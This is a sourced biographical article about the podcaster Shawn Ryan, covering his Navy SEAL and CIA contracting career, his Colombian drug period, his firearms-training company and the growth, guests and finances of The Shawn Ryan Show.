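# Shawn Ryan: from Navy SEAL and CIA contractor to podcast host

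## What did Shawn Ryan do as a Navy SEAL and a CIA contractor?

Shawn Ryan is an American podcaster who served as a US Navy SEAL and later worked as an armed security contractor for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In December 2015 he founded Vigilance Elite, a company that teaches shooting and self-defence, and since December 2019 he has hosted *The Shawn Ryan Show*, a podcast whose interviews can run past five hours. His public standing depends heavily on his earlier career. Reece Peck, a CUNY professor who studies right-wing influencers, told Mother Jones for a July 2025 profile that it is hard to find anyone more credible than a critic of the establishment who once worked inside it. Publicity for Ryan still lists his SEAL and CIA work before his podcast, as in Small Wars Journal's *Target Intelligence* (2026), a notice for a documentary series he presents.

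"Shawn Ryan" is a professional name. Mother Jones reported that his lawyers have argued in legal disputes that he adopted it because he feared his service would put him on a terrorist hit list. The magazine also noted that many former SEALs and CIA employees live publicly under their own names. Ryan is not the television writer of the same name who created *The Shield*.

### SEALs, contractors and the Global Response Staff

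The SEALs (the name stands for sea, air and land) are the Navy's main force for special operations, military work that small, specially selected units carry out. The SEAL teams belong to Naval Special Warfare Command, which has about 11,000 personnel, including boat crews and support staff, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Every SEAL must pass Basic Underwater Demolition/SEAL training, or BUD/S, and then SEAL Qualification Training, according to the Navy's personnel site, MyNavyHR. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that it takes almost two years to get from recruit training to a first platoon.

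Blackwater, a private security company founded by the former SEAL officer Erik Prince, supplied armed guards in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a 2024 interview with the broadcaster Megyn Kelly, transcribed by The Singju Post, Ryan compared its business to that of a general contractor on a building job. A government department states how many people it wants and with what qualifications, and the company finds, vets and trains them. The CIA also hired guards this way.

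The Global Response Staff (GRS) is the CIA's own security force. *CIA's security group emerges from shadows* (2012), a Washington Post report republished by HeraldNet, describes how GRS teams protect CIA officers when they meet informants in dangerous places. The teams map escape routes, pat down the informants and stand ready to shoot. A former official told the Post that they do not learn languages or write intelligence reports. At the time, about 125 GRS members were working abroad at any one time, and at least half were contractors. The rest were permanent CIA employees.

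A CIA officer is a government employee, while a contractor works for the agency under a contract, sometimes through a company. In the GRS, both could do much the same job. Contractors often earned $140,000 or more a year, typically went abroad for 90 or 120 days at a time, and had to find their own health and life insurance. Permanent staff earned slightly less, usually supervised, and had benefits. The CIA job notice for GRS staff lists government health cover and sick leave, and requires at least six years of military, intelligence or police experience. In Ryan's case, "CIA contractor" therefore means a bodyguard for spies, not a spy. The work was dangerous, and five of the 14 people who died on duty for the CIA between 2009 and the end of 2012 were GRS contractors.

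The Post dated the unit's creation to after the September 11 attacks, but Grey Dynamics' *The Global Response Staff (GRS)* (2025), written with guidance from a former member, traces it to a protection team that the CIA set up in 1991 and renamed later that decade. By either account, the unit existed by the time Ryan left the Navy.

### The Navy, 2001 to 2006

The start of Ryan's career is the best documented part. He enlisted at 18, shortly before September 11, 2001, and graduated from BUD/S the following year, according to a biographical summary the Navy sent to the reporter Seth Hettena. Hettena (2024) reported these details in *The Shawn Ryan Show*, a newsletter article with the same title as the podcast.

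Ryan told Kelly that he entered boot camp in July 2001 and reached the SEAL teams around 2003, which matches the usual two years of training. He said recruiters for the Marines' reconnaissance troops and the Army's Green Berets had turned him away before a Navy recruiter asked whether he had heard of the SEALs. He arrived at BUD/S weighing about 130 pounds, among Olympic athletes and men who had already been to war. He says he got through Hell Week, five days of exercise with minimal sleep, by thinking only about reaching the next meal or medical check.

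Ryan served in SEAL Team 8 and then SEAL Team 2. Accounts of what he did there differ somewhat. Mother Jones reports that he went to Haiti in 2004, the year President Aristide fell, and regretted that other troops had the job of removing Aristide. When Ryan listed his deployments for Kelly, he left out Haiti and said his first was to Germany, "a really boring deployment". He could have gone to both countries on a single tour with Team 8, but neither account connects them.

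The magazine's outline of Ryan's service omits his tour in Afghanistan, which he plays down himself. He told Kelly that he moved to Team 2 for the tour, which began in the late summer of 2005, when the Navy was replacing the SEALs who had suffered heavy losses in Operation Red Wings, the mission depicted in the film *Lone Survivor*. He stayed three months. As he remembers it, his platoon carried out one raid, took a couple of prisoners and fired no shots, and then an admiral pulled the unit out of the country.

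After that tour, Ryan decided not to deploy again once his enlistment ended. "I went to the teams to go to war," he told Kelly, and he "wasn't getting enough" of it. He told his superiors about his decision and asked to spend the rest of his enlistment abroad. As a result, he went to Baghdad in late 2005 or early 2006 for about four months.

The accounts of Baghdad differ on a more important point. Mother Jones reports that Ryan hoped for combat and ended up guarding Iraqi politicians. Ryan agrees that he did guard duty and that nothing was happening, but in the transcript at The Singju Post he also describes a second phase. Roadside bombs that fired a slug of metal through the doors of Humvees were killing soldiers from regular Army units, so his lieutenant offered the SEALs' help. They trained those soldiers in surveillance and shooting for a couple of weeks, worked out where the bombs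 kept going off, and placed sniper teams along the routes, each with one or two of the soldiers attached. "We started killing bad guys," he said. The magazine's profile doesn't mention this, and no public record confirms or disproves it. His account is specific and describes the kind of work SEAL snipers did in Iraq in those years, so it may well be true, but it rests on his word. It is also the only fighting from his Navy years that he described to Kelly.

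He left the Navy in 2006, after about five years in uniform and roughly three in the teams.

Dan Barkhuff, a retired officer from Ryan's SEAL team, gives the harshest judgement of those years. He told Mother Jones that Ryan was "like a C-minus SEAL" who could shoot adequately but whom nobody would have put in charge. He remembered teammates making fun of Ryan, and thought Ryan had trouble telling professional soldiering from what he saw on a screen. Barkhuff was speaking nearly twenty years later, about a former subordinate whose fame plainly annoys him. He said the four or five SEALs in his text-message group agree, but the magazine quotes none of them.

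The profile also quotes no teammate who disagrees with Barkhuff. The veterans in it who speak warmly of Ryan, such as the former Green Beret Ryan Hendrickson, were guests on his podcast. They praise what the interviews did for them but offer no opinion on how he performed in Iraq. Barkhuff, who was there and is hostile to Ryan, does confirm that he was a SEAL and disputes only how good he was.

### Blackwater and the CIA

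The documents don't cover Ryan's career after this point. Mother Jones reports that he tried real estate and failed, but it attributes the next two steps, Blackwater and the GRS, to Ryan himself. When the magazine sent the podcast a list of questions, a spokesperson invited it to check the facts against Ryan's past statements. The account below is therefore almost entirely his. None of this is evidence that he made the work up, since the CIA does not discuss the GRS and a real contractor from those years would have little paperwork to show a reporter.

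Ryan told Kelly that after the Navy he wanted a career in business, tried a lot of things, and then entered a fire academy, which did not work out. A SEAL who had been with him in Afghanistan suggested Blackwater. Ryan was reluctant because he had seen the company's guards at work overseas and disliked it. The friend said this was a different project, with a month-long tryout, for a client he could not name.

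About six months later, Ryan received an email with instructions on where to report and what gear to bring. The vetting took place at the back of Blackwater's compound and began with a fitness test and timed shooting. The instructors kept the pass marks secret, so candidates knew they had passed a day only when they turned up for the next one. Then came staged situations with role players and paint-like training rounds. Candidates could not fight their way out of many of these situations, and the instructors wanted to see who stayed calm and avoided shooting civilians. Candidates also had to extract a person under protection and show that they could drive and conduct surveillance. Ryan says he was told only at the end that the client was the CIA.

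The friend had told Ryan that candidates needed at least six years in special operations, but Ryan had spent about three years in the SEAL teams and about five in the Navy altogether. He told Kelly it was "six years" from SEAL training through the teams. Perhaps the company relaxed the requirement when it was short of people, or perhaps the friend overstated it.

The sequence that he gave Kelly is also more tangled than the usual summary of Blackwater followed by the CIA:

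- two tours, he thinks, with Blackwater, which was already supplying him to the CIA as a subcontractor
- a couple more with another company, SOC
- two on merchant ships, guarding against pirates, in the rush of such contracts that followed the hijacking of the *Maersk Alabama* in 2009
- a contract directly with the CIA, after the agency got back in touch with him

Ryan says the agency asked him back after seeing him work. If that is true, it counts against Barkhuff's low grade, but Ryan is again the only source.

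In these accounts he has said much more about getting the job than about doing it. He called it "a protection type gig", which is what the GRS was, and put the pay at between $550 and $1,000 a day. At those rates, earning the $140,000 a year that the Post reported would take between 140 and 255 days, or roughly two tours of 90 or 120 days, which is the pattern the paper described. He knows how the trade worked, as one would expect of someone who had been in it. He later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disagrees with much of what he took part in, as a SEAL or as a contractor, but named no particular operation.

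### "14 years" and "over 20 deployments"

Chabot's *Inside the Mind of a CIA Contractor*, an interview that *Soldier of Fortune* magazine ran in December 2022, credits Ryan with 14 years of combat service, over 20 deployments to combat zones, 14 areas of operations, and combat in both Iraq and Afghanistan. The biography at IMDb's *Shawn Ryan* gives the same figures in almost the same words. The two probably copy one text, most likely from Ryan or his company, so they don't count as independent sources. Mother Jones gives no totals and describes "a short stint as a Navy SEAL" and a slightly longer career in contracting.

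Ryan told Kelly that his Navy and CIA careers lasted 14 years combined and that the agency part was "a little shy of nine", which leaves about five for the Navy. He told Chabot that the idea for Vigilance Elite came about six months after he stopped contracting. He founded the company in December 2015, so he would have stopped around the middle of that year, 14 years after boot camp.

This works as a span of time but not as a measure of "combat service", because it includes nearly two years of training, the dull tour in Germany, the months in business and at the fire academy, and the long breaks that contractors took between assignments. Nine years with the agency also seems too long. Mother Jones places his move to Blackwater just after its guards killed 17 civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in September 2007. That was less than eight years before the middle of 2015, and he did the anti-piracy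 work in between. He may even have left the agency around 2013, because he told Kelly he spent a couple of years in South America between leaving and starting therapy in 2015 or 2016.

The 20 deployments are harder to judge. Ryan counts two combat deployments as a SEAL, so at least 18 must have been as a contractor. He described about six of those to Kelly, which leaves a dozen or more for the direct CIA contract. Eighteen tours of 90 or 120 days would total four and a half to six years abroad. Ryan could just about have done that if he worked steadily from late 2007 to mid-2015, and shorter trips would make it easier. If he stopped in 2013, he would have had to be overseas almost without a break.

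Neither biography lists the 14 areas of operations, but the number is plausible for this line of work. Glen Doherty, a GRS contractor who died in the 2012 attack in Benghazi, had served in about ten places besides Libya, his sister said in the report HeraldNet carried. One was Mexico City, so contractors' postings are not always in war zones.

The claim of combat in Afghanistan has the least evidence. If it refers to his time as a SEAL, Ryan himself has said that nobody in his platoon fired a shot on that tour. He may have seen fighting there later as a contractor, but he did not mention any when he described those years to Kelly. Others have exaggerated his record further when introducing him. The show notes for his appearance on the podcast Modern Wisdom (2022) credit him with "decades working behind enemy lines", which is more time than he has ever claimed to have spent with the Navy and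 the CIA combined.

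## How did Ryan go from contracting to founding Vigilance Elite?

Ryan says he spent the end of his contracting career and some time afterward using and selling drugs in Colombia. He has described those years in several interviews, and almost everything known about them comes from him.

Ryan told Kelly that he first went to Colombia as a traveller, after a break-up during his time with the CIA. As a recruit he had hoped to join SEAL Team 4 and work against drug traffickers, and he still wanted to see the region. He kept going back, and moved to Medellín near the end of his GRS work. According to Mother Jones, he had started abusing opiates after a hernia operation in 2006, and in Colombia he began using sedatives and cocaine and then dealing drugs.

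Ryan has described the scale of the dealing in two very different ways. In 2022 he told Mike Ritland, another former SEAL with a podcast, that he never handled "bricks" and would buy 50, 60 or maybe 100 grams, already in bags. Two years later, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told Kelly about "drug networks". He said he started at street level, met dealers in clubs, found their suppliers, and then found the suppliers' sources. He built contacts in Peru, Panama, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic, and tried San Pedro Sula in Honduras because it was then known as one of the most dangerous places in the world, though he "didn't get very far there".

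The two versions may be closer than they seem. He mostly described to Kelly a chain of people he could buy from, and mentioned no quantities, customers or profits. He could have known a wholesaler and still bought 100 grams at a time. But he also told her that he had reached "a pretty high level" and felt he was running his own operations, which goes well beyond the story he told Ritland. He had reason to understate the operation to protect himself, or to exaggerate it to tell a better story. No authority has confirmed either version. Colombian police did not answer the magazine's questions, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration said it does not comment on active investigations.

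Ryan says an overdose in the mid-2010s convinced him that he had to stop, but he left only after a doorman warned him that Colombia's federal police were watching him. He got rid of everything, walked a route through town designed to expose anyone following him, booked flights to a couple of places from an internet café, and took one. On Ryan's show, the film director Peter Berg asked him whether the surveillance was real or cocaine paranoia. Ryan answered, "This was real," but he had been taking a lot of cocaine, and whether he was right depends on what the doorman knew.

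Back in the United States, he weaned himself off cocaine but kept drinking and taking pills. After a suicidal crisis, he looked for a therapist who was a Vietnam veteran or had otherwise seen combat. When he could not find one, he searched online and chose a woman in South Florida who had never treated a combat veteran and whose politics were well to the left of his. He saw her twice a week for three and a half years and later credited her with teaching him how to interview. He also persuaded a close friend with a heroin addiction to see her, and then began recommending her to other special operations veterans. By September 2022 he was discussing his sobriety in public, according to Modern Wisdom's show notes.

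### The founding story

Chabot and Mother Jones date the founding of Vigilance Elite to December 2015, though neither cites a company filing. Ryan's recollections are hard to reconcile with that date.

Ryan told Chabot that he had the idea six months after leaving contracting, but he told Kelly that he spent a couple of years on his drug network after leaving the agency. Six months is too short for that, and the return home and the crisis also have to fit. *Shawn Ryan and the Meaning of Hero*, Foster's 2026 magazine interview, includes a photograph supplied by Ryan's show of him in Yemen, working for the CIA "circa 2013". If the caption is right, he could have left the agency later that year or in 2014, spent a year or two mostly in Colombia, and been home by late 2015. The six months would then be wrong. Or perhaps most of the Colombian period overlapped with his last contracts, and he later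 came to remember it as a separate stage.

In either case, Ryan started the company and the therapy at nearly the same time. Mother Jones describes the therapy first and then the company, and that order may be correct. But Ryan dates the therapy only to "probably 2015, 2016", so he may have set up the company before he had properly begun to recover.

Ryan's account of what inspired him conflicts with the company's stated founding date. He told Chabot that he had been watching phone footage of mass shootings and noticed that people caught up in them did not know where to go, how to move or where to hide. Asked what made him want to teach, he said, "I think it was the terror attack on the airport in Brussels." Suicide bombers struck the airport on 22 March 2016, three months after the stated founding date, so the attack cannot have been the reason he founded the company.

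Ryan said "I think" and was looking back about six years, so he may have been remembering the Paris attacks of November 2015, which fit the date much better. Or he may have registered a company in December with only a loose plan, and Brussels pushed him to start giving classes. Both statements could then be true, but a lot would have to fit into 2016. The notes to a Firearms Nation podcast episode, *Shawn Ryan the Vigilant Guardian*, advertise a 2016 event, so they probably date from that year. They describe him as already teaching rifle and handgun classes, and by his own account he had first tried and dropped a different kind of class. His general motive, alarm at seeing bystanders freeze, is believable even if Brussels didn't prompt him to start.

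### From home safety to shooting

Ryan's first classes taught simple things people could do at home if someone broke in, and mindset, meaning alertness and how to think under threat. They were not about guns, and they "never really took off", he told Chabot. He asked himself what everyone wanted to see, and decided they "wanted to see operators like me shooting guns".

Ryan changed his plan again after his first shooting class. He had meant to teach tactics, such as how to move and work with others during a gunfight, but students who asked for "tactical stuff" could not hold a pistol correctly. He concluded that most people who carried guns had no idea how to use them. He made the fundamentals his main subject and kept advanced work for those who could do it safely. He said that someone still learning to change a magazine had no business doing drills that combine shooting, moving and communicating.

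Much of this was also a sales pitch against his competitors. Ryan said that in other companies' videos he had seen some instructors who made things up as they went along, frightened their students, or taught material far too advanced for them. He presented himself as the relaxed alternative. He liked to quote a client who had trained with several instructors from similar backgrounds and said he only wanted to protect his family in church and wasn't planning on going to Iraq. Ryan was equally modest about equipment, carrying a nearly standard Glock pistol and calling most add-on parts "crap".

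This is sensible advice for beginners, and it gave him less to show off than the tactical courses he criticised. How well he taught is less clear. He told Chabot that his students retain everything and that nobody who gave his methods a proper try had ever gone back to their old ones, but no instructor could know that. He also said that many students came back for more classes, which is better evidence but still his own account.

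The company marketed his background along with its lessons. The Firearms Nation notes list 14 years of combat experience, a figure later biographies repeat. They also list work protecting athletes at the Olympics in Greece, which would have been in 2004, while he was in the Navy. They mention a second role alongside the company, as an outreach consultant for Veterans Advocacy Services, an organisation that supports special operations veterans.

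### The name

Those notes already use the name Shawn Ryan, so he had adopted it professionally within about a year of founding the company. According to Mother Jones, he made the change soon after starting the business and its YouTube channel. He has resisted attempts to publish his birth name ever since. His lawyers have cited the fear of a terrorist hit list, both for him and for his family. His current lawyer, Tim Parlatore, who has also represented Donald Trump, gave Mother Jones much the same reason by email.

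Sceptics point to veterans who use their real names, some of them far better known for their service than Ryan was in 2016. Two of them, Marcus Luttrell, the survivor of Operation Red Wings, and Rob O'Neill, who says he killed Osama bin Laden, appeared in one of Ryan's early videos. Barkhuff, the retired officer from Ryan's team, thinks the pseudonym is another way for Ryan to make himself seem important. He called Ryan "a vanilla SEAL" acting like the hero of the thriller *Taken*.

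Ryan's stage name did little to hide him from people who had worked with him, because he showed his face on YouTube and advertised which SEAL teams he had served in. But it could make it harder for strangers to find his home address or relatives. Habit may also have played a part. Ryan told Foster that in his earlier work "you didn't want to have any public footprint at all". Nobody has produced evidence of a specific threat, but he could have taken the precaution without one, and the name may also have been good for business.

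### The videos take over

Ryan started the YouTube channel to advertise the classes. Mother Jones describes his persona in the videos as a renegade insider giving away an elite's tactical secrets. By 2018 many of the videos were entertainment in their own right. Posts on the company's website, Shawn Ryan Show, include a fireside session from August of that year in which Ryan, Luttrell, O'Neill and others swapped stories about SEAL training. It looks like a trial run for the podcast he launched sixteen months later.

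The next month, Shawn Ryan Show released *10 Survival Tips You Don't Know from Navy SEALs*, the first in an "Alaska Survival Series" that Ryan made with Jeff Reid, a former SEAL who races sled dogs. The two men then explained how to build a shelter and light a fire without a lighter. In January 2019 Ryan compared two very similar Glock pistols, and members of his team emptied their pockets to show what they carried every day.

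In early April 2019, Vigilance Elite uploaded two videos of Keanu Reeves training with Ryan for *John Wick: Chapter 3 – Parabellum*, about six weeks before the film premiered on 17 May, according to Task & Purpose's *Watch a Navy SEAL vet train Keanu Reeves to clear a room*. Clearing a room means entering it and dealing with any armed opponents inside. One of the videos ran for 19 minutes.

Taran Butler was Keanu Reeves's main firearms teacher for the first three John Wick films, and Ryan added some tips for the third, according to OutdoorHub's *Keanu Reeves’ Tactical Training for John Wick 3 Looks Spot-on* (2019). SOFREP's *Keanu Reeves Trains with SEAL Shawn Ryan for John Wick Chapter 3* explains that shooting quickly at paper targets in fixed positions can win tournaments without preparing anyone for a real fight, so Ryan had Reeves practise against opponents in realistic settings. SOFREP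 could not tell whether the aim was a more realistic film or whether Reeves was simply interested in guns.

The videos reached many people beyond those who might book a class. Veterans' news sites ran them, as did a hunting and fishing site, a men's magazine and an entertainment site. The A.V. Club's *Just 19 minutes of your old pal Keanu Reeves training* called Vigilance Elite "terrifyingly named". Maxim's *Watch a Former Navy SEAL Train Keanu Reeves to Clear a Room* said the Florida company trained police and civilians. SOFREP repeated the claim of more than 20 combat deployments. Many readers must have first heard of Ryan through this coverage, as the SEAL who trained John Wick. More than three years later, the Modern Wisdom notes still listed Reeves first among the things listeners would learn about.

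Room clearing is also the kind of advanced material that Ryan kept from most of his paying students. Showing it to viewers was not dishonest, because he was cautious about teaching it to people with loaded guns in their hands, and viewers at home were only watching. A film star storming a room also draws a bigger audience than a lesson on gripping a pistol.

Mother Jones says he tried a survival reality show first, then the Reeves video, before finding success with interviews. The company's posts suggest a different order, in which he kept making survival videos well after he began the interviews. The Alaska videos came before the Reeves video, but they were instructional. The survival contest came later, in Shawn Ryan Show's *Survival Showdown Mindset Challenge* (2021), which introduced it as "a new concept" more than a year after the podcast began. Two of Ryan's paying supporters on Patreon,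 a subscription site for creators, had 15 minutes and $125 to spend in a sporting goods shop. In the imagined scenario, they were fleeing to the woods with their families to avoid a compulsory government vaccine. A maker of long-life food sponsored the episode and provided the prize. A second episode followed that March, according to Shawn Ryan Show, and in May Ryan was still posting evasion exercises and advice on what to carry.

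### Does the company still teach?

Ryan probably no longer teaches firearms classes, at least not to the public. In the *Soldier of Fortune* interview, he spoke of his classes in the present tense and said demand was very high. He planned to put the fundamentals courses online that year, along with drills that needed neither an outdoor range nor 500 rounds a day. But a 2024 copy of his official biography at Shawn Ryan Show calls him the founder of Vigilance Elite without mentioning firearms classes. The only coaching it mentions is for veterans who want to use their skills in civilian work. In *REMAIN EVER VIGILANT*, Nutrient Survival, the food company that sponsored the contest, describes Vigilance Elite as a business whose mission is to preserve history through unfiltered stories, which describes the podcast.

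In June 2026, the menu on the Shawn Ryan Show website listed shows, a shop, advertising, a newsletter and a tip line, but no courses, though Ryan may still teach privately. The old survival tips and gun comparisons remain on the site as blog posts.

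## How did The Shawn Ryan Show become a major podcast?

Ryan released the first episode of *The Shawn Ryan Show* on Christmas Eve 2019. He had taught himself to run the cameras and sound, and he filmed in a low-budget studio in his attic, according to the news site Semafor, which interviewed him in January 2025. The cameras could record for only 30 minutes, a problem for interviews that last several hours.

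The early guests were mostly veterans of special operations, who talked about their missions and their lives afterwards. Ryan told Semafor that traditional news outlets did too little to cover the military from the point of view of soldiers on the ground, and that hosts of military shows talked too much about themselves. "Nobody could make it about their guest," he said. Ryan had learned in therapy to let people talk, and he had few war stories of his own compared with his guests.

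Ryan's 2021 interview with DJ Shipley, a second-generation SEAL who served on SEAL Team Six, is the earliest episode to have passed 5 million views, according to Mother Jones. Shipley told the magazine that he had bottled everything up all his life, and that he wept for an hour after the interview. Ryan later told the conservative podcaster Brett Cooper that seeing "a man like that be vulnerable" captivates millions of people. The views built up over several years, so they don't show how many people were watching in 2021.

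Ryan released episodes slowly at first. He was putting out two a month in December 2022, according to Cumulus Media's *The Shawn Ryan Show Joins The Cumulus Podcast Network* (2022), a press release from the radio company that had just signed him. He reached episode 62 in June 2023 and about 160 by January 2025. That summer he was releasing a new one nearly every Monday and Thursday. Ryan doesn't list the faster pace among his reasons for the show's success, but it must have helped. A larger audience, in turn, paid for the staff he needed to make more episodes.

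### How big is the audience?

The show's YouTube subscriber count is the easiest figure to track over time. The most precise count comes from *Top Charts do YouTube* (2025), a statistics page from vidIQ, which sells tools to YouTube creators. Daylight Media, which took over the show's advertising in October 2025, supplied the round figure of a billion views.

| Date | YouTube audience | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
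| December 2022 | over 900,000 subscribers | Cumulus Media |
| August 2024 | nearly 3 million subscribers | Hettena |
| July 2025 | over 4 million subscribers | Mother Jones |
| 11 October 2025 | 5.06 million subscribers, 1.38 billion views | vidIQ |
| 13 October 2025 | over 1 billion views | Daylight Media |

The latest firmly dated subscriber count is from 11 October 2025. The channel had gained about 130,000 subscribers in the previous month, so it presumably has well over 5 million by now.

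Hettena's figure dates from the week Ryan released his interview with Donald Trump, so the channel had more than tripled in size before its biggest political guest appeared. Its growth rose from roughly 100,000 subscribers a month before the interview to about 150,000 a month over the following year. Politics may have sped up the growth, but Ryan had already built an audience before most of the politicians came on the show.

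These figures don't measure how many people watch regularly. The subscriber count can include people who subscribed years ago and no longer watch. Some of Ryan's subscribers probably came for Vigilance Elite's gun videos, since the channel is eight years old, according to vidIQ, and so predates the podcast. The view count includes repeat plays, and one person can account for hundreds of views.

In its pitch to advertisers, the Shawn Ryan Show claims 643 million views and 159 million hours watched, or about 15 minutes per view, for interviews that usually last for hours. It lists 4.6 million subscribers but promises to put a product in front of 1.1 million viewers, about a quarter as many. The 643 million is hard to reconcile with vidIQ's total of 1.23 billion views in mid-September 2025, when the channel had 4.9 million subscribers. The show's figure may be old or may leave out short videos.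 Ryan's separate channel for clips had 2.64 million subscribers and 1.59 billion views that month, according to vidIQ's *YouTube Top Charts* (2025).

The Shawn Ryan Show reached first place on Spotify's podcast chart in October 2024 and was in Spotify's top ten for the year. The yearly ranking is better evidence of a lasting audience because it reflects a whole year of listening, while a single popular episode can briefly put a show in first place. Both rankings cover only Spotify, and they compare the show with its competitors without giving the size of its audience.

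Surveys can cover every podcast service at once. For *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q2 2026* (2026), Edison Research asked 5,006 Americans who listen to or watch podcasts every week which shows they had played in the past seven days. Ryan came 39th in the company's ranking for the last quarter of 2025, two places below NPR's *Up First* and nine above Ben Shapiro, according to Barrett Media's *The Joe Rogan Experience Earns Top Spot on Edison Research’s Top 50* (2026). He was still outside the top 20 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), which covers that later quarter despite its title.

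The show's rankings of first on Spotify and 39th in the country can both be right because Edison counts each person once, however many hours they listen. A show with very devoted fans can therefore rank higher on other measures than in Edison's survey. Joe Rogan, the best-known podcaster in the United States, also ranks differently depending on the measure. Edison had him first that quarter. Boykin-Patterson (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan Dethroned on YouTube by Podcaster Half His Age* that by December 2026 he was third among podcasts by YouTube subscribers, with 21.2 million, second by American watch time on YouTube, and third in Apple's ranking for the year.

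### From veterans to "the Rogan slot"

Ryan said in 2022 that he wanted to "take the Rogan slot" because he was "going real broad" and getting bored with special operations. He had gone to Mexico for psychedelic therapy that year, and told Cooper he came back determined to do whatever he wanted. Mother Jones dates his fascination with the paranormal to the same trip.

UFO witnesses soon became some of his most popular guests. Michael Herrera, a former Marine, told Ryan that in Indonesia in 2009 he had seen a hovering craft larger than a football field, guarded by armed men who spoke like Americans. That episode had 5.6 million views by the time McGill University's Office for Science and Society published *Meet the New Rogan. Same as the Old Rogan*, a critical article about the show, in 2025. An interview with the neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman had about 1.5 million. Herrera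 still resembled the earlier guests, since he was a veteran describing a mission. A.J. Bauer, who studies conservative media at the University of Alabama, offered Mother Jones a commercial explanation: most people would rather click on a UFO link than on a detailed account of CIA atrocities.

By the middle of 2024, the show was hard to categorize. On the official Shawn Ryan Show episode list, the guests for episodes 119 to 125 included an Arizona sheriff discussing the border, the journalist Annie Jacobsen discussing nuclear war, the Afghan resistance commander Ahmad Massoud, a physicist who had directed the CIA's research on psychics, Erik Prince of Blackwater, and the actor Gina Carano.

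The show turned to politics that same year. Hettena noted that Tucker Carlson, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Vivek Ramaswamy had appeared in the months before Trump did in August. JD Vance followed in September. Ron DeSantis, Tulsi Gabbard, Kash Patel and Pete Hegseth were also guests. Hegseth's episode brought Ryan the most attention in Washington, because Democratic senators quoted Hegseth's remarks about women in combat at his January 2025 confirmation hearing for defence secretary. Semafor reported that Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist candidate for president of Romania, had invited Ryan to Europe to publicise the dispute over that country's 2024 election.

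Ryan told Semafor that once he had interviewed one politician, "every politician wants to come on", and that he did not want to run "the Republican show". He said he had briefly discussed an appearance by Kamala Harris, but it never happened. Later Democratic guests included Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who talked with him for more than four hours in July 2025, and Hunter Biden, the former president's son, who appeared that December. By then Ryan had also interviewed two serving members of the Trump administration, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, and his political guests still came mostly from the Republican side.

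Ryan told Semafor that much of the show's success comes from how he chooses guests. He said he finds people himself or through earlier guests, avoids anyone on a book tour, and tries not to let famous politicians overshadow the veterans. The first claim is believable, since few bookers would have found Herrera. He seems to apply the book tour rule more loosely. The episode notes for Sean Webb, a writer on consciousness, and Aliia Roza, who says she was a Russian agent, both link to books that were available for preorder.

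### Founders, AI and military drones

Webb was also the guest on episode 62, an early episode about AI titled "How Artificial Intelligence will Manipulate the World" and released on 19 June 2023 (Shawn Ryan Show, 2023). The notes to *SRS #62 Sean Webb* begin with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, which had made the subject topical. But Webb is best known for a self-help book, *Mind Hacking Happiness*, and he spent part of the conversation on his own spiritual experiences. The episode had more in common with Ryan's interviews about psychics than with his later technology interviews.

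AI became a regular subject in 2025. On 10 April, Ryan released an interview about the future of warfare with Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software and AI to armies and intelligence agencies. Nearby episodes on the show's official list feature a Catholic priest, a Green Beret who fought in secret in Vietnam, and two Christian authors discussing the Resurrection.

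Company founders became frequent guests that summer. The podcast directory Podm8 lists 20 episodes between 17 July and 22 September 2025. Four guests ran technology companies: Valar Atomics, Coinbase, Boom Supersonic and Aetherflux. Four others discussed special operations, the Benghazi attack or captivity in Colombia, the kind of story that had once made up the whole show. The last episode featured Sriram Krishnan, senior policy adviser for AI at the White House.

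Several makers of military technology followed in the autumn:

- Trae Stephens, co-founder of Anduril, which builds drones and other autonomous weapons, in an episode whose notes appear at Shawn Ryan Show
- Brandon Tseng, a former SEAL and co-founder of Shield AI, who discussed a fighter jet flown by AI in Shawn Ryan Show's *SRS #247 Brandon Tseng*
- Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, an American drone maker with Defense Department contracts

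Ryan has also interviewed Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI to supply training data to clients including OpenAI and the Defense Department, according to show notes reposted by VoiceRank. The show's review of 2025 listed "technological warfare" among the year's main themes.

These guests broadly agree with one another. According to the notes, Tseng wants AI to protect soldiers and keep the United States ahead in autonomous systems, and Bry wants American leadership in aviation and ethical AI in drones. Sankar returned in March 2026 and argued that AI would make American workers more capable instead of replacing them, according to *#288 Shyam Sankar*, a summary on the podcast summary site Shortform. Most of them sell this technology to the government, and Krishnan's job was to promote American dominance in it, so they had good reason to be optimistic. David Fajgenbaum, by contrast, is a doctor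 who uses AI to find new uses for existing medicines.

The notes describe the guests' views on AI but not Ryan's. A 2023 title was about AI that would manipulate the world, and a 2025 title was "The First AI Fighter Jet to Outsmart Top Gun." Titles advertise a guest's subject, so these two aren't evidence of Ryan's own position or of a change in it.

### The money

Patreon supporters helped pay for the show in its early days. Ryan's first major distribution deal came on 14 December 2022, when Cumulus Media agreed to distribute and market the podcast and sell advertising for old and new episodes. Cumulus owned 405 radio stations and ran a podcast network. It reported that the show had ranked as high as 55th and was regularly among Apple's top 200.

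Ryan told Semafor that, by January 2025, half of his revenue came from advertising, some placed automatically and some sold by Ryan himself. The other half came from Patreon, merchandise and equity deals with businesses that advertised on the show. He had so much coming in that he wanted to hire a chief executive and concentrate on the interviews.

The equity deals can give Ryan a stake in a sponsor's success as well as a fee for mentioning it. He told Forbes that by the end of an interview, the audience is so attached to the guest that "they just want to support them". Sponsors in late 2025 included an online therapy service, a gold dealer, a maker of survival food and the video game *Call of Duty*. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, sponsored several episodes, and Ryan interviewed its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, that autumn. Shopify was not a listed sponsor of that episode,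 and there is no evidence that the interview was part of a deal.

Ryan signed with Daylight Media in October 2025; Podnews dates the announcement to the 13th. Daylight, a new company from the team behind the podcast studio QCODE, took over selling advertising, distributing and marketing the show, and finding new uses for the brand. The two sides share the revenue, but the announcement doesn't give the split. Ryan's company keeps full ownership of the show and control over its content. He said the deal would help him reach a wider audience "while maintaining the creative control our listeners expect".

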